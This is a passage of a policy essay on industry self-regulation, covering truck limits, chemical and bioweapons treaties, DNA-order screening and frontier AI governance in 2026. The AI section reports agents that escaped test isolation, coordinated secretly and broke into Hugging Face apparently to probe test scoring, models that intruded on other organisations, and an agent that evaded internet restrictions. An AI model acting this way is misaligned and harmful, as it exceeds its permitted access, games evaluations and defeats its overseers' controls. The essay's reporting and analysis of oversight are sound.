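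His main test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their business, though the limits looked like rules to protect the roads. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served only one station, and so did not compete with the railway, could carry 14,000.

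Stigler compared the limits in all 48 states. States allowed heavier trucks if farmers owned many trucks, if the roads were good, and if the railways mostly made long hauls, where trucks threatened them less. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, for which the effect of good roads could have been due to chance. Even so, the study shows how an industry's interests can shape a technical limit that appears to be about safety.

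The chemical industry's 1991 proposal for wider inspections fits this theory quite well, though it also shows that a self-interested proposal can be a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains the economist Sam Peltzman's related point that rules with real safety benefits can still favour large firms. Drug testing protects patients, for example, but an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The small American chemical makers who opposed the treaty in 1997 had a similar complaint.

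Stigler's theory explains the worst treaty failures less well. Chemical companies gained nothing from the vetoes over Syria, and governments ran the secret nuclear programmes. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article says he overclaimed in the article's best-known line, that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

### When firms keep their promises

In 1982, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a middle course he called enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes rules for its own plant, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The firm's compliance staff do most of the checking and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The agency audits their work and can prosecute a firm for breaking the rules it wrote. Facility agreements under the chemical treaty resemble the first half of this scheme, because they fit general rules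 to one plant and need official approval.

Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed the idea in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, arguing that a regulator should start with persuasion and move up through warnings and civil penalties to prosecution or the loss of a licence. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020), the gentle steps work only if the regulator can and will use the severe ones. Regulation of American nuclear power includes all of these steps, but under the weapons treaties a veto can block the most severe one.

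Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted to give citizens' groups a formal role in regulation, partly to guard against capture. INPO's confidentiality rules this out. Braithwaite adds in *Responsive Regulation*, on his website, that the best firms can raise standards and get weaker firms to follow. INPO has probably done some of this, but Responsible Care shows that it doesn't happen automatically.

Firms often regulate themselves because they fear that a government will otherwise do it. City Journal, arguing for self-regulation of AI, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies regulate themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, tests this motive, using conservation-group membership in each American state as a sign of how likely new regulation was.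 Toxic releases fell more where membership was higher. The measure is indirect, since a state with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or customers who care more about pollution.

Firms may make a promise under threat and then fail to keep it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether firms keep such promises, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. An EPA policy reduced the penalties for facilities that found, reported and corrected their own violations. A facility that used the policy was in effect claiming to police itself, and Short and Toffel could examine its later compliance.

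Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

This seems to conflict with the idea that firms need a threat, but Maxwell and his colleagues studied pressure on a whole industry, while Short and Toffel studied pressure on a particular facility. A manager who signs up to escape a specific penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed, whereas regular inspections continue after the facility has signed up. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's suggestion that activists can help by providing "another set of eyeballs".

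The finding about poor compliers suggests that programmes will have trouble reforming an industry's worst members. The cases of Philadelphia Electric and TEPCO are consistent with it. But the facilities in the study chose whether to report themselves, so those that kept their promises may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they say that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. Both industries have also had powerful safety regulators, so their success is compatible with Short and Toffel's conclusion.

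### How far the comparison can go

Six regimes are a small sample, and they are not independent. WANO copied INPO, and managed access in the Additional Protocol came from the chemical treaty.

A more serious problem is that the industry-run programmes dealt with accidents and pollution, while the state-run regimes dealt with weapons. If they had swapped tasks, the results might have been very different. The table therefore can't show whether firms or governments are better at enforcement in general.

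Nobody knows what would have happened under other arrangements. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Safeguards probably helped, but so did alliances, cost and the fear of retaliation, and the forecast may have been too pessimistic to begin with.

Governments also chose some of these rules partly because industry would accept them. A stricter chemical treaty might have caught more violations, but the Senate might have rejected it. Firms' cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they welcome strong rules, because the rules they would have opposed most may never have reached a final text.

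### Conditions that researchers could test

Evidence from more industries could get around some of these problems. The cases suggest that a leading role for firms will help under these conditions:

- One firm's accident costs its competitors money. Weak members should then improve sooner after a bad review in programmes with a shared insurer than in programmes without one. Researchers would need to count accidents rather than policies sold, because Trout notes that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers or encourage mere box-ticking.
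- An outsider can measure the result. Members should improve faster on outcomes that they must report publicly, as American factories do with toxic releases, than on outcomes that only the firm sees. Responsible Care's pollution record is a warning that publicity alone may not be enough.
- A regulator keeps inspecting. If Short and Toffel are right, members should keep fewer of their promises in places where the regulator cuts its inspections.

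It will probably do harm under these conditions:

- Firms set the threshold that decides which plants the rules cover. An unusual number of plants should then report output just below it, and some of the plants that escape should be as dangerous as those covered.
- Large firms write rules with high fixed costs. Small competitors should then leave the industry without any fall in the accident rate among the firms that remain.
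- The programme admits almost anyone and expels nobody. Firms with poor records should then be especially keen to join, and should improve no faster afterwards than similar firms outside.
- Reviewers keep serious findings from any authority that could act on them. The same faults should then turn up in one review after another.

If the government is the likely violator, the firms' role should make little difference to whether it cheats. Iraq and North Korea fit that prediction, but the state owned the nuclear plants in both countries. A better test would be a case where a government tried to divert material from privately run plants.

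## Biotechnology: a failed inspection treaty and voluntary DNA screening

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors and no agency like the OPCW. Governments spent six years negotiating a state-centric inspection system and then abandoned it. Private companies have meanwhile set up their own checks on made-to-order DNA, an important ingredient, and this industry-first scheme is still running.

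Under the convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. Since 1987, members have also been supposed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as their highest-security laboratories. Nobody checks these reports, and for decades fewer than half of the members sent one. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, reported that the convention had 140 members, including Iraq, North Korea and Libya, but no formal way to monitor them.

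### Declarations, visits and investigations

In 1991 the members asked a group of experts whether verification was feasible. The experts concluded that some measures would help, and in 1995 governments began to negotiate a binding protocol. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

Each state would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, such as certain vaccine plants and high-security laboratories. International staff would visit some declared sites at random and make other visits to clear up questions about a declaration. A state that suspected a violation could also request an investigation, much like a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

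Supporters did not expect these visitors to catch anyone making weapons. *Allergic Reaction* (Rosenberg, 2001) cites a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a government would ideally hide a germ weapons programme in a commercial plant, which gives it an excuse to buy the equipment. If the government has to declare the plant and visitors may come, it will probably build a secret site instead, which is riskier and which spies may notice. Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol and chaired a verification group at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Her argument has some merit, but Syria later ran such secret sites under the stricter chemical treaty.

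### What the drug companies objected to

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represented the companies behind most of the world's new medicines. Its members had more reason than chemical firms to worry about theft, because a drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, which a thief could grow from a few living cells. According to a November 1999 bill in Congress, losing one strain to an inspector could cost a company billions of dollars.

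The industry had also become warier of inspections because of a 1994 visit that the State Department handled poorly. A Russian team toured a Pfizer site in Indiana under a separate agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States.

Some of the industry's objections were about whether visits would work. Industry officials argued that a violator with advance notice could clean up before inspectors arrived, Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld. This concern was reasonable, because microbes leave less evidence than a missing tonne of thiodiglycol, and a small starting culture can replace a destroyed stock.

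PhRMA opposed only part of the protocol. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), a joint article with FAS experts, its representatives accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but rejected visits that required no accusation. FAS considered those visits essential, while PhRMA thought they would do too little good to justify the risk to secrets and reputations.

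The two groups agreed on several protections to put into American law. The manager of a private site, not the government, would decide what visitors could see. The owner would have to approve any declaration about the site before it went abroad, and companies could comment on proposed inspectors. The first protection would have weakened inspections most. Managers know best which equipment is secret, but those with something to hide would also have decided what inspectors saw.

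### Washington's own reasons

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States would not accept the protocol, even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues mainly that inspections designed for chemicals would not work for biology. Only a limited number of plants make the direct ingredients of chemical weapons, and the corrosive materials in them require recognisable equipment. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be misused. Mahley said that the number of potentially relevant American sites was in the thousands or even tens of thousands and changed constantly.

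Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were not the most likely violators. Mahley said his government had considered the most intrusive inspections that were physically possible and found that even those would not produce reliable information.

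He also argued that visits might expose American research into defences against germ weapons, and that a competitor could learn a drug company's market plans from the capacity of its plant. Another objection was that some governments wanted the protocol to end the informal export controls that Western countries coordinated.

Rosenberg considered the complaint about weakness disingenuous, because American negotiators had weakened the text themselves. They had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites, opposed declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants, obtained a ban on taking samples during visits, and let the host country control access. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the talks, and concluded from all of them that such visits would increase confidence and that the hosts could protect their secrets. The United States submitted no official trial reports.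 These trials have the same limitation as the chemical ones, because their hosts were cooperating.

### Did the industry kill the protocol?

The United States rejected the protocol partly because of concerns about proprietary information, the reason Wasil and colleagues give, but it probably would have rejected it anyway. PhRMA had accepted two of the protocol's three main elements, declarations and investigations, but not routine visits. The government rejected all three. If trade secrets had been the main problem, the obvious compromise would have been to drop the visits and keep the other two.

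American agencies had also been running secret biodefence projects, one of which involved a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, as The New York Times revealed in September 2001. Officials at the Pentagon and the CIA therefore had good reason to keep foreign visitors away. Rosenberg had already accused officials of encouraging companies to complain and then using the complaints as cover for their own concerns. She pointed out that Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable".

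The companies helped weaken the draft, which made it easier to dismiss as useless. Their lobbying therefore contributed to the outcome, even if it did not decide it. European drug companies, some of them in the same multinational groups as the American ones, worked with governments that supported the protocol. This suggests that American companies might have accepted more if their government had asked.

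American support would not have guaranteed success either. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* says that hard-line members of the non-aligned group were no keener on a protocol than the United States. The American refusal meant they did not have to say so. But it was the American decision that ended the talks, and Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called it "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

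Chemical firms had joined trial inspections before their treaty was finished, but the drug companies got involved late and mainly tried to limit the harm to themselves. They also had less to gain, because few people blamed antibiotic makers for anthrax bombs, so supporting inspections would do little for their reputations.

Some industry experts later attempted what the chemical firms had done. A group working with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, drew up detailed plans for trial inspections at drug plants. CSIS (2004) explains that earlier industry groups had disputed the common view that monitoring would necessarily give away trade or defence secrets. The work was useful, but it came three years after the negotiations had collapsed.

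### Verification returns to Geneva

Members avoided formal talks on verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to discuss verification and six other topics. In December 2025 the group failed to agree on a final report and added more sessions.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. But the details matter, because software that might help to spot an unusual outbreak or a suspicious purchase would still need someone to supply the data, and no treaty gives anyone a right to demand it.

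When the working group met in August 2026, American diplomats questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so any of the three countries could block the draft.

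By the end of that session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the report, but no state has to stand by any paragraph if the whole report fails. The final week of talks was set for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)).

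Even a successful report would not create an inspectorate. The draft's section on verification mostly lists possible topics for further discussion, and its two new bodies would deal with scientific advice and international cooperation. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over transfers of materials and technology, with some states wanting easier access and others a continued right to refuse. Much the same argument divided negotiators in 2001.

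### DNA companies write their own rules

Biologists can order genes online. The customer sends a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and a company makes the DNA and mails it. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a short piece of smallpox DNA this way. No government then required companies to check such orders, although export rules and laws on possessing dangerous pathogens covered some.

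Companies now check DNA orders in two ways. The first is customer screening, in which they check who is buying. A university laboratory with a known address and a plausible project will have little trouble, while a buyer with no institution may have to answer many questions. The second is sequence screening, in which software compares the order with databases of known genes and flags anything that resembles part of a dangerous virus, bacterium or toxin. A biologist then reviews the match, since many dangerous microbes share ordinary genes with harmless relatives. If the biologist is still concerned, the company can question the customer, refuse the order or call the police.

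In 2009 DNA synthesis companies disagreed over how much of the screening people should do. A mostly German trade group, the International Association Synthetic Biology, drafted a code under which a trained person would examine each suspicious match. Two larger companies, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed having software compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. That would be faster and cheaper because biologists would not have to investigate false alarms, but a fixed list misses new dangers, as the chemical treaty's schedules do.

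The stricter approach won. The trade group adopted its code in early November 2009. Later that month DNA2.0, GeneArt and three other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose common protocol also required human experts to review suspicious orders. The five companies said they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

The US health department published draft guidance days later and a final version in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and in some respects less strict than the companies' existing practice. It focused on the pathogens and toxins that American law controls, while the consortium's database also drew on other countries' lists. In this case, the firms wrote a fairly demanding rule before the state wrote one.

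The companies had good reasons to do so. They were few, they knew the science, and they expected governments to regulate them if they did nothing. An attack using mail-order DNA would also have damaged all of them. Still, the cheap proposal shows that the industry came close to adopting a weaker standard. Competition has since made the strict one harder to afford.

Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters cost $500 around 2009, at 50 cents a letter, and a specialist spent half an hour checking it at $60 an hour. The check cost $30, or 6 percent of the price. At 8 cents a letter, the gene costs $80, and the same check costs 37.5 percent of the price. These figures are illustrative, and most orders never need a specialist, but the price of DNA has fallen steeply while a biologist's time has not become cheaper, so a company that skips the checks saves more each year relative to its prices.

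### From guidance to obligation

In 2023 the US government updated its guidance to cover more kinds of genetic material and the makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA. The new guidance also recommended screening much shorter sequences. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework requiring scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers who publicly declared that they screened their orders and customers. The requirement was due to take effect in spring 2025.

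This was a clever way to reach suppliers without a new law, since so much American biology depends on federal grants. But it left out companies that took no federal money, and it relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

President Trump stopped the framework from taking full effect. In May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, so that screening would be "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Grant recipients who broke the new rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for enforcement instead of voluntary declarations, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. But the deadline passed in August without a replacement, leaving scientists less certain which rules applied to them while they waited for the stricter policy.

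Only Congress can make screening compulsory for every American supplier. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo proposed this in 2023, but their bill expired at the end of that Congress. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced another bill, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers.

The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require sellers of the most worrying DNA, and of machines that make it, to verify that customers have a legitimate need. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on the text before it becomes law. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024.

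Some companies that screen have supported compulsory rules, which would impose the cost on their cheaper competitors too.

### How many companies really screen?

The consortium has grown from five members to several dozen, and people still quote its original estimate that members hold 80 percent of world capacity. The figure comes from the industry, and no independent body has confirmed it. Production capacity is also the wrong measure if the worry is a single dangerous order. A malicious buyer needs only one supplier who doesn't ask questions, as Khan's network found with centrifuge parts.

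Some companies outside the consortium screen orders on their own, and others may buy the service from a specialist. But nobody publishes a reliable list of which companies screen, and a customer in a country without rules can order from abroad.

A company's promise to screen DNA orders does not show that it screens them well. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped DNA that should have been flagged, in a test the FBI had approved. One test cannot establish how companies treat every kind of customer, but it is better evidence than a statement on a company's website.

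The consortium can refuse or remove members, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. It publishes no regular audits that would let customers compare members. Much of this resembles Responsible Care before 2005. An important difference is that DNA companies all do the same fairly narrow task, which makes it easier to agree on what good screening looks like.

### A repair to the screening software

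Sequence screening relies on new dangerous genes resembling known ones. AI protein-design tools make that less dependable because they can propose proteins that may work like a known toxin but have sequences that look different.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used screening software had missed many such redesigned proteins. The team, led from Microsoft, alerted the government and the industry well before publishing. The software's developers, DNA companies and biosecurity experts then worked together on improvements. The updated tools caught on average about 97 percent of the designs the researchers considered most likely to work.

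The remaining 3 percent is a reason for concern, but nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful, because the researchers worked only on computers and did not make any. They kept the most sensitive data out of the article and let the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent body in Geneva, control access to that data.

This is the strongest recent case for industry leadership in biotechnology. The people who found the fault could take it directly to the few teams able to fix it, and the repair took only months. However, an update protects the public only if suppliers install it, and this one did nothing about companies that used no screening software.

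### Where a regulator is missing

Of the conditions that seem to make industry leadership useful, the one biotechnology meets best is that outsiders can measure performance. An authorised tester can send a DNA synthesis company a suspicious order and see whether the company catches it, whereas nobody can easily test whether a nuclear operator will prevent a meltdown. A regulator could run these tests regularly, without warning, and publish the pass rates. Unlike Responsible Care's audits, the tests would check the result.

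DNA companies share losses less than nuclear operators do. An attack would hurt every DNA company's reputation, but the companies have no common insurer like the nuclear industry's NEIL. A small supplier that competes on price may also care less about the industry's reputation than a large one does.

The danger that strict rules will drive out small companies looks manageable because non-profit groups now offer free screening software. Reviewing the matches still takes skilled staff, and a small company might need to share those staff with other companies.

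The missing condition is a regulator that keeps inspecting suppliers. A federal buyer can refuse to buy from a supplier that admits it does not screen, but that does little about one that claims to screen and does it badly. A government would have to add tests and penalties to the standard, experts and quick repairs that the consortium has supplied.

DNA screening can make it harder for a private buyer to obtain dangerous material, but a state can build its own synthesis machines or order its suppliers to skip the screening. Only other governments can deal with that problem, and since 2001 they have had no agreed way to inspect one another's laboratories.

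## Frontier AI: who writes, checks and enforces the rules in 2026

AI companies, like DNA suppliers, wrote their own safety rules before governments wrote any for them. By December 2026, six of them had signed an accord with the White House, three were planning their own standards body, and the European Union and several American states had passed binding laws. Outside those laws, the companies still take most of the measurements and choose who checks them, and no authority can fine them simply for breaking a promise.

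### Company policies and early promises

An AI company's safety policy usually lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Staff test new models for those abilities, and the company promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set level. Anthropic published one of the first such policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each company writes its own policy, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

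Governments at first asked AI companies only for voluntary commitments. Starting in July 2023, 16 companies made such commitments to President Biden's White House. These included testing their models internally and externally, making progress on sharing information, and developing ways to detect AI-generated content, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, many of them the same ones, promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set.

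*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. It broke the commitments into specific actions and gave credit for each one a company had publicly disclosed. The average company earned just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score for this was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero.

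This method gives no credit for strong defences that a company keeps secret, so the low score on securing model weights may partly reflect caution about disclosure. The high scores are also hard to interpret because, as FedScoop pointed out, some companies might have taken the same steps without a pledge.

The Seoul promise led some companies to publish safety policies. In 2025, when about 20 companies had signed it, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies. But Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its word. Google denied this, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

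Anthropic's original policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that pledge in February 2026, and no public authority had to approve the change. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the pledge now no longer applies when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

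### Who caught the runaway agents?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to be cut off from one another.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

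METR published its own investigation in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Outsiders with technical skill provided this useful detail, but only after the damage had been done.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest test was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. The company disclosed a fourth case in September.

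The companies also imposed the first consequences on themselves. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It announced a wider pause in September after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. The pauses cost OpenAI money, but the company decided when to start them and set the conditions for ending them.

Government action came later. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices, in which the FTC is likely to demand documents and testimony from executives.

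The FTC can order a company to change its conduct, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, only for breaking a later order. It has long treated a broken public promise, for example about privacy, as deception. The FTC may therefore be able to act against a company that breaks a voluntary safety commitment, if it can show that the company misled its customers.

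Criminal punishment is harder because the main federal hacking law covers intentional intrusion, and OpenAI denies intending any. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* that this denial should not settle the matter, since prosecutors who hear one normally "investigate to see what actually happened".

### The White House Accord

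On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The accord has four layers. First, each company monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to get into systems without permission. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any faults. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure managers act on them.

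An analysis published by Mondaq, a legal news service, lists gaps in the accord. It sets no penalties, and no agency supervises compliance. It does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and companies do not have to publish the results. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee should ensure it is fixed, but the company does not have to delay a release in the meantime.

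The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense" to put these steps into law. Some were already taking similar steps or had promised to, so the accord may change little at those companies.

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

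The auditors should start work up to a month before the standards exist, so at first they may have nothing fixed to audit against. They could help the company write the standards, but they would later be checking their own work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. The best current practice reaches only the first level. The paper recommends that the leading companies soon adopt the second, at which auditors would see more private information and examine the whole organisation as well as a single model. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

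They also want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business from these changes. But they make a specific criticism of present arrangements, which is that companies can heavily influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it, and the accord does not settle any of the three.

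### A standards body on the FINRA model

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, which would pay for technical staff and computing power (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

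Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Nobody has said how it would enforce its standards.

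The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees American brokerage firms and gets most of its money from their fees. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects their books, and can fine, suspend or expel firms.

Federal law gives FINRA its power. It generally requires a brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves FINRA's rules, can change them, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects FINRA itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not lawfully hold such power without government supervision.

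Under this arrangement, a broker cannot escape a fine by resigning from FINRA. But a public agency's involvement does not guarantee success. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, and neither uncovered his fraud before it collapsed in 2008.

An AI company could resign from the planned body, or never join. Expulsion would hurt a company only if customers, insurers or government buyers required membership. The body would also be more exposed to competition law than FINRA, which has considerable protection from such suits because the SEC supervises it. Rival AI companies that jointly punished a member would have no similar defence. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Fear of competition lawsuits helped to stop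 the chemical industry's association from expelling anyone.

The companies are not wholly to blame for the missing agency. Stan reports that they first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Google has separately proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision, which would be much closer to FINRA than the body it is now helping to set up.

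### Laws with penalties

Europe has the clearest example of co-regulation. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The companies also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

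No company has to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still show the European Commission that it obeys the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The safety chapter applies to the most powerful models. Companies must assess serious risks, often with help from independent evaluators. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If that rule covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it.

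California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

The definition of an incident may be a bigger weakness. The 2025 law covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in at another company that injures nobody could easily fall outside the definition. The Hugging Face attack might therefore not have counted as an incident, although it was probably the most alarming event of the year.

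According to Crowell & Moring, California added laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits. States need both kinds of rule, because developers could otherwise skip the audit or hire a friendly consultant to do it. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation nationwide.

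### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Early press reports gave slightly different lists of signatories.

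Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Including training and internal use matters because the summer's intrusions happened during the companies' own tests. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to publish results that are not sensitive.

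The wording on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to continue as before. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set none.

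The signatories of Macron's Paris Call, who include AI firms, agreed on no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026). The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion. Without the two leading AI powers, the declaration creates nothing comparable to the duties governments owe one another under the chemical treaty.

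The Dumfries House Principles for AI are newer still and less demanding. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, before executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Under the principles, developers and users should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their backers do not intend the principles to shape regulation (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)).

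| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who measures | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
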